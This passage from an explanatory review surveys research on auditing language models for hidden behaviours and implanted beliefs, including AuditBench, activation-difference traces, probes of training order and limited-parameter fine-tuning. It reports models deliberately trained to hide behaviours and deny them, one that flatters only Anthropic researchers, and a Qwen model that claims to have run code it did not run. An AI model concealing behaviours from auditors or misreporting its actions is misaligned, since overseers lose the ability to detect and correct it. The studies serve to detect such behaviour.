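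Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used harder targets. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool, which had another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools for reading or changing activations helped with some models, but often made no difference or distracted the investigator.

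How the models had been trained made a large difference to how often the behaviour was found. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models with documents describing the behaviour and others with conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to stop them confessing. Averaged across the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The text-continuation tool found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest group, while no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points on the hardest. An investigator who knew the training method would therefore know better which tools to try and how much to trust a search that found nothing. None of the tools gave access to the training data, so the study doesn't show how many of the missed behaviours the data would have revealed.

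### Traces of training in the finished model

Sheshadri and colleagues had one of their successes by getting a model to reveal its training data. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this in conversation, but did much better when it could make the model write the *user's* side. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because such users had appeared in its training conversations, and the investigator followed up the clue.

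Activations can contain clues too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{earlier}}_j(x_n) \right)$$

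Here $x_n$ is one of the texts and $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$. When the researchers translated this average difference into words, they got "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. The average would be expected to contain little of interest if fine-tuning affected only the model's responses to the subject it was trained on. Adding the average difference to the model's activations also made the model write text that resembled the training documents.

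An AI agent with these results and five questions for each model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without them did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first agent also got most of the details right in 30 per cent of cases, against 1 per cent for the second. So the earlier weights can sometimes substitute for the training data, at least for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. An investigator who learns that the subject is baking still has to find out the model's specific beliefs, such as what temperature it thinks is right.

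The traces are much weaker after more ordinary training. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special documents with an equal quantity of web text, none of the agents reliably identified even the broad subject. Training a model to be a general chatbot left few or no traces. Slocum and colleagues also used an equal mixture to implant false beliefs, so this method might well have missed those beliefs.

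Finished models can also retain some information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on facts about famous people, replacing each name with a random string of letters. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group at a time. Afterwards, the model's average activations for the six groups lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Probes distinguished people in the first group from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, including people left out of the probes' training data. After 30 more rounds of training on all six groups mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

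If the navigation assistant had learned from old posts that the bridge was closed and from newer ones that it was open, a probe of this kind might show which claim it had learned more recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their probes using the training order, which an outsider wouldn't know. But the direction from the fifth group to the sixth also put the earlier groups in the right order. They suggested that someone who can fine-tune a model might therefore be able to learn something about the order of its pre-training data, perhaps by teaching it two sets of invented facts and measuring the direction between them. They left testing this for future work.

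Even if the method worked on pre-training, its dates could be wrong. Giving one group three times as much training moved it further towards the "recent" end of the line. A hoax that appeared four thousand times in the training data might therefore look newer than a correction that appeared once, even if the correction came later.

Fine-tuning can also expose a model's existing tendencies. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in a hidden form should need less change to show it openly. They divided the score after this training by the score after the same training without the limit.

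With 5 per cent of its weights free to change, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.64 for claiming to have run code that it hadn't run. It scored 0.00 for angrily attacking the user and for recommending hard drugs. This matched an earlier large search, which found prompts that triggered the first behaviour but not the other two. The investigator doesn't need the training data or the triggering prompt, but must suspect the right behaviour and choose suitable comparisons. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They also studied behaviours rather than beliefs, so it is unclear whether a model that secretly "believes" a claim would learn to assert it faster than one that had only encountered the words.

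### What outsiders can obtain

Only a few developers publish enough for a full study of training. Bayazit and colleagues relied on public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They sampled the training data of Pythia and OLMo, but for BLOOM they had to use a different collection of web text with similar proportions of languages. The K2-Horizon release adds much larger models to the public checkpoints.

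Storage and computing needs are manageable if researchers limit which checkpoints they save and which tests they run. One checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model takes up about 750 gigabytes, so ten would need about 7.5 terabytes. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommend choosing 8 to 15 checkpoints, close together early in training and further apart later, and running only the most relevant tests on each. Students can use Pythia's public checkpoints or access OLMo's through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs the models for them.

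For many other open models, including some Qwen and Llama models, developers publish the finished weights and often the weights from before post-training, but not the full training data. Minder and colleagues could identify narrow fine-tuning about as well by comparing the final model with its pre-trained version as by comparing it with the chatbot version it was fine-tuned from. An outsider with both sets of weights can also build crosscoders.

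Outsiders studying a closed commercial model can usually only compare its answers with those of older versions, while the company keeps those available. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models without seeing the weights. Kane and colleagues think such services could be modified to support their test. Outsiders can't run influence functions without the weights, but a developer could run them, or simply search its training text for a claim, and give an auditor the relevant passages without releasing the whole dataset.

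Outsiders could also study an open model trained on similar text as a substitute. Different training runs agree much more on common words than on rare ones, so this would probably work for a belief about Paris but would be a poor way to learn what the navigation assistant believes about Marsh Street.
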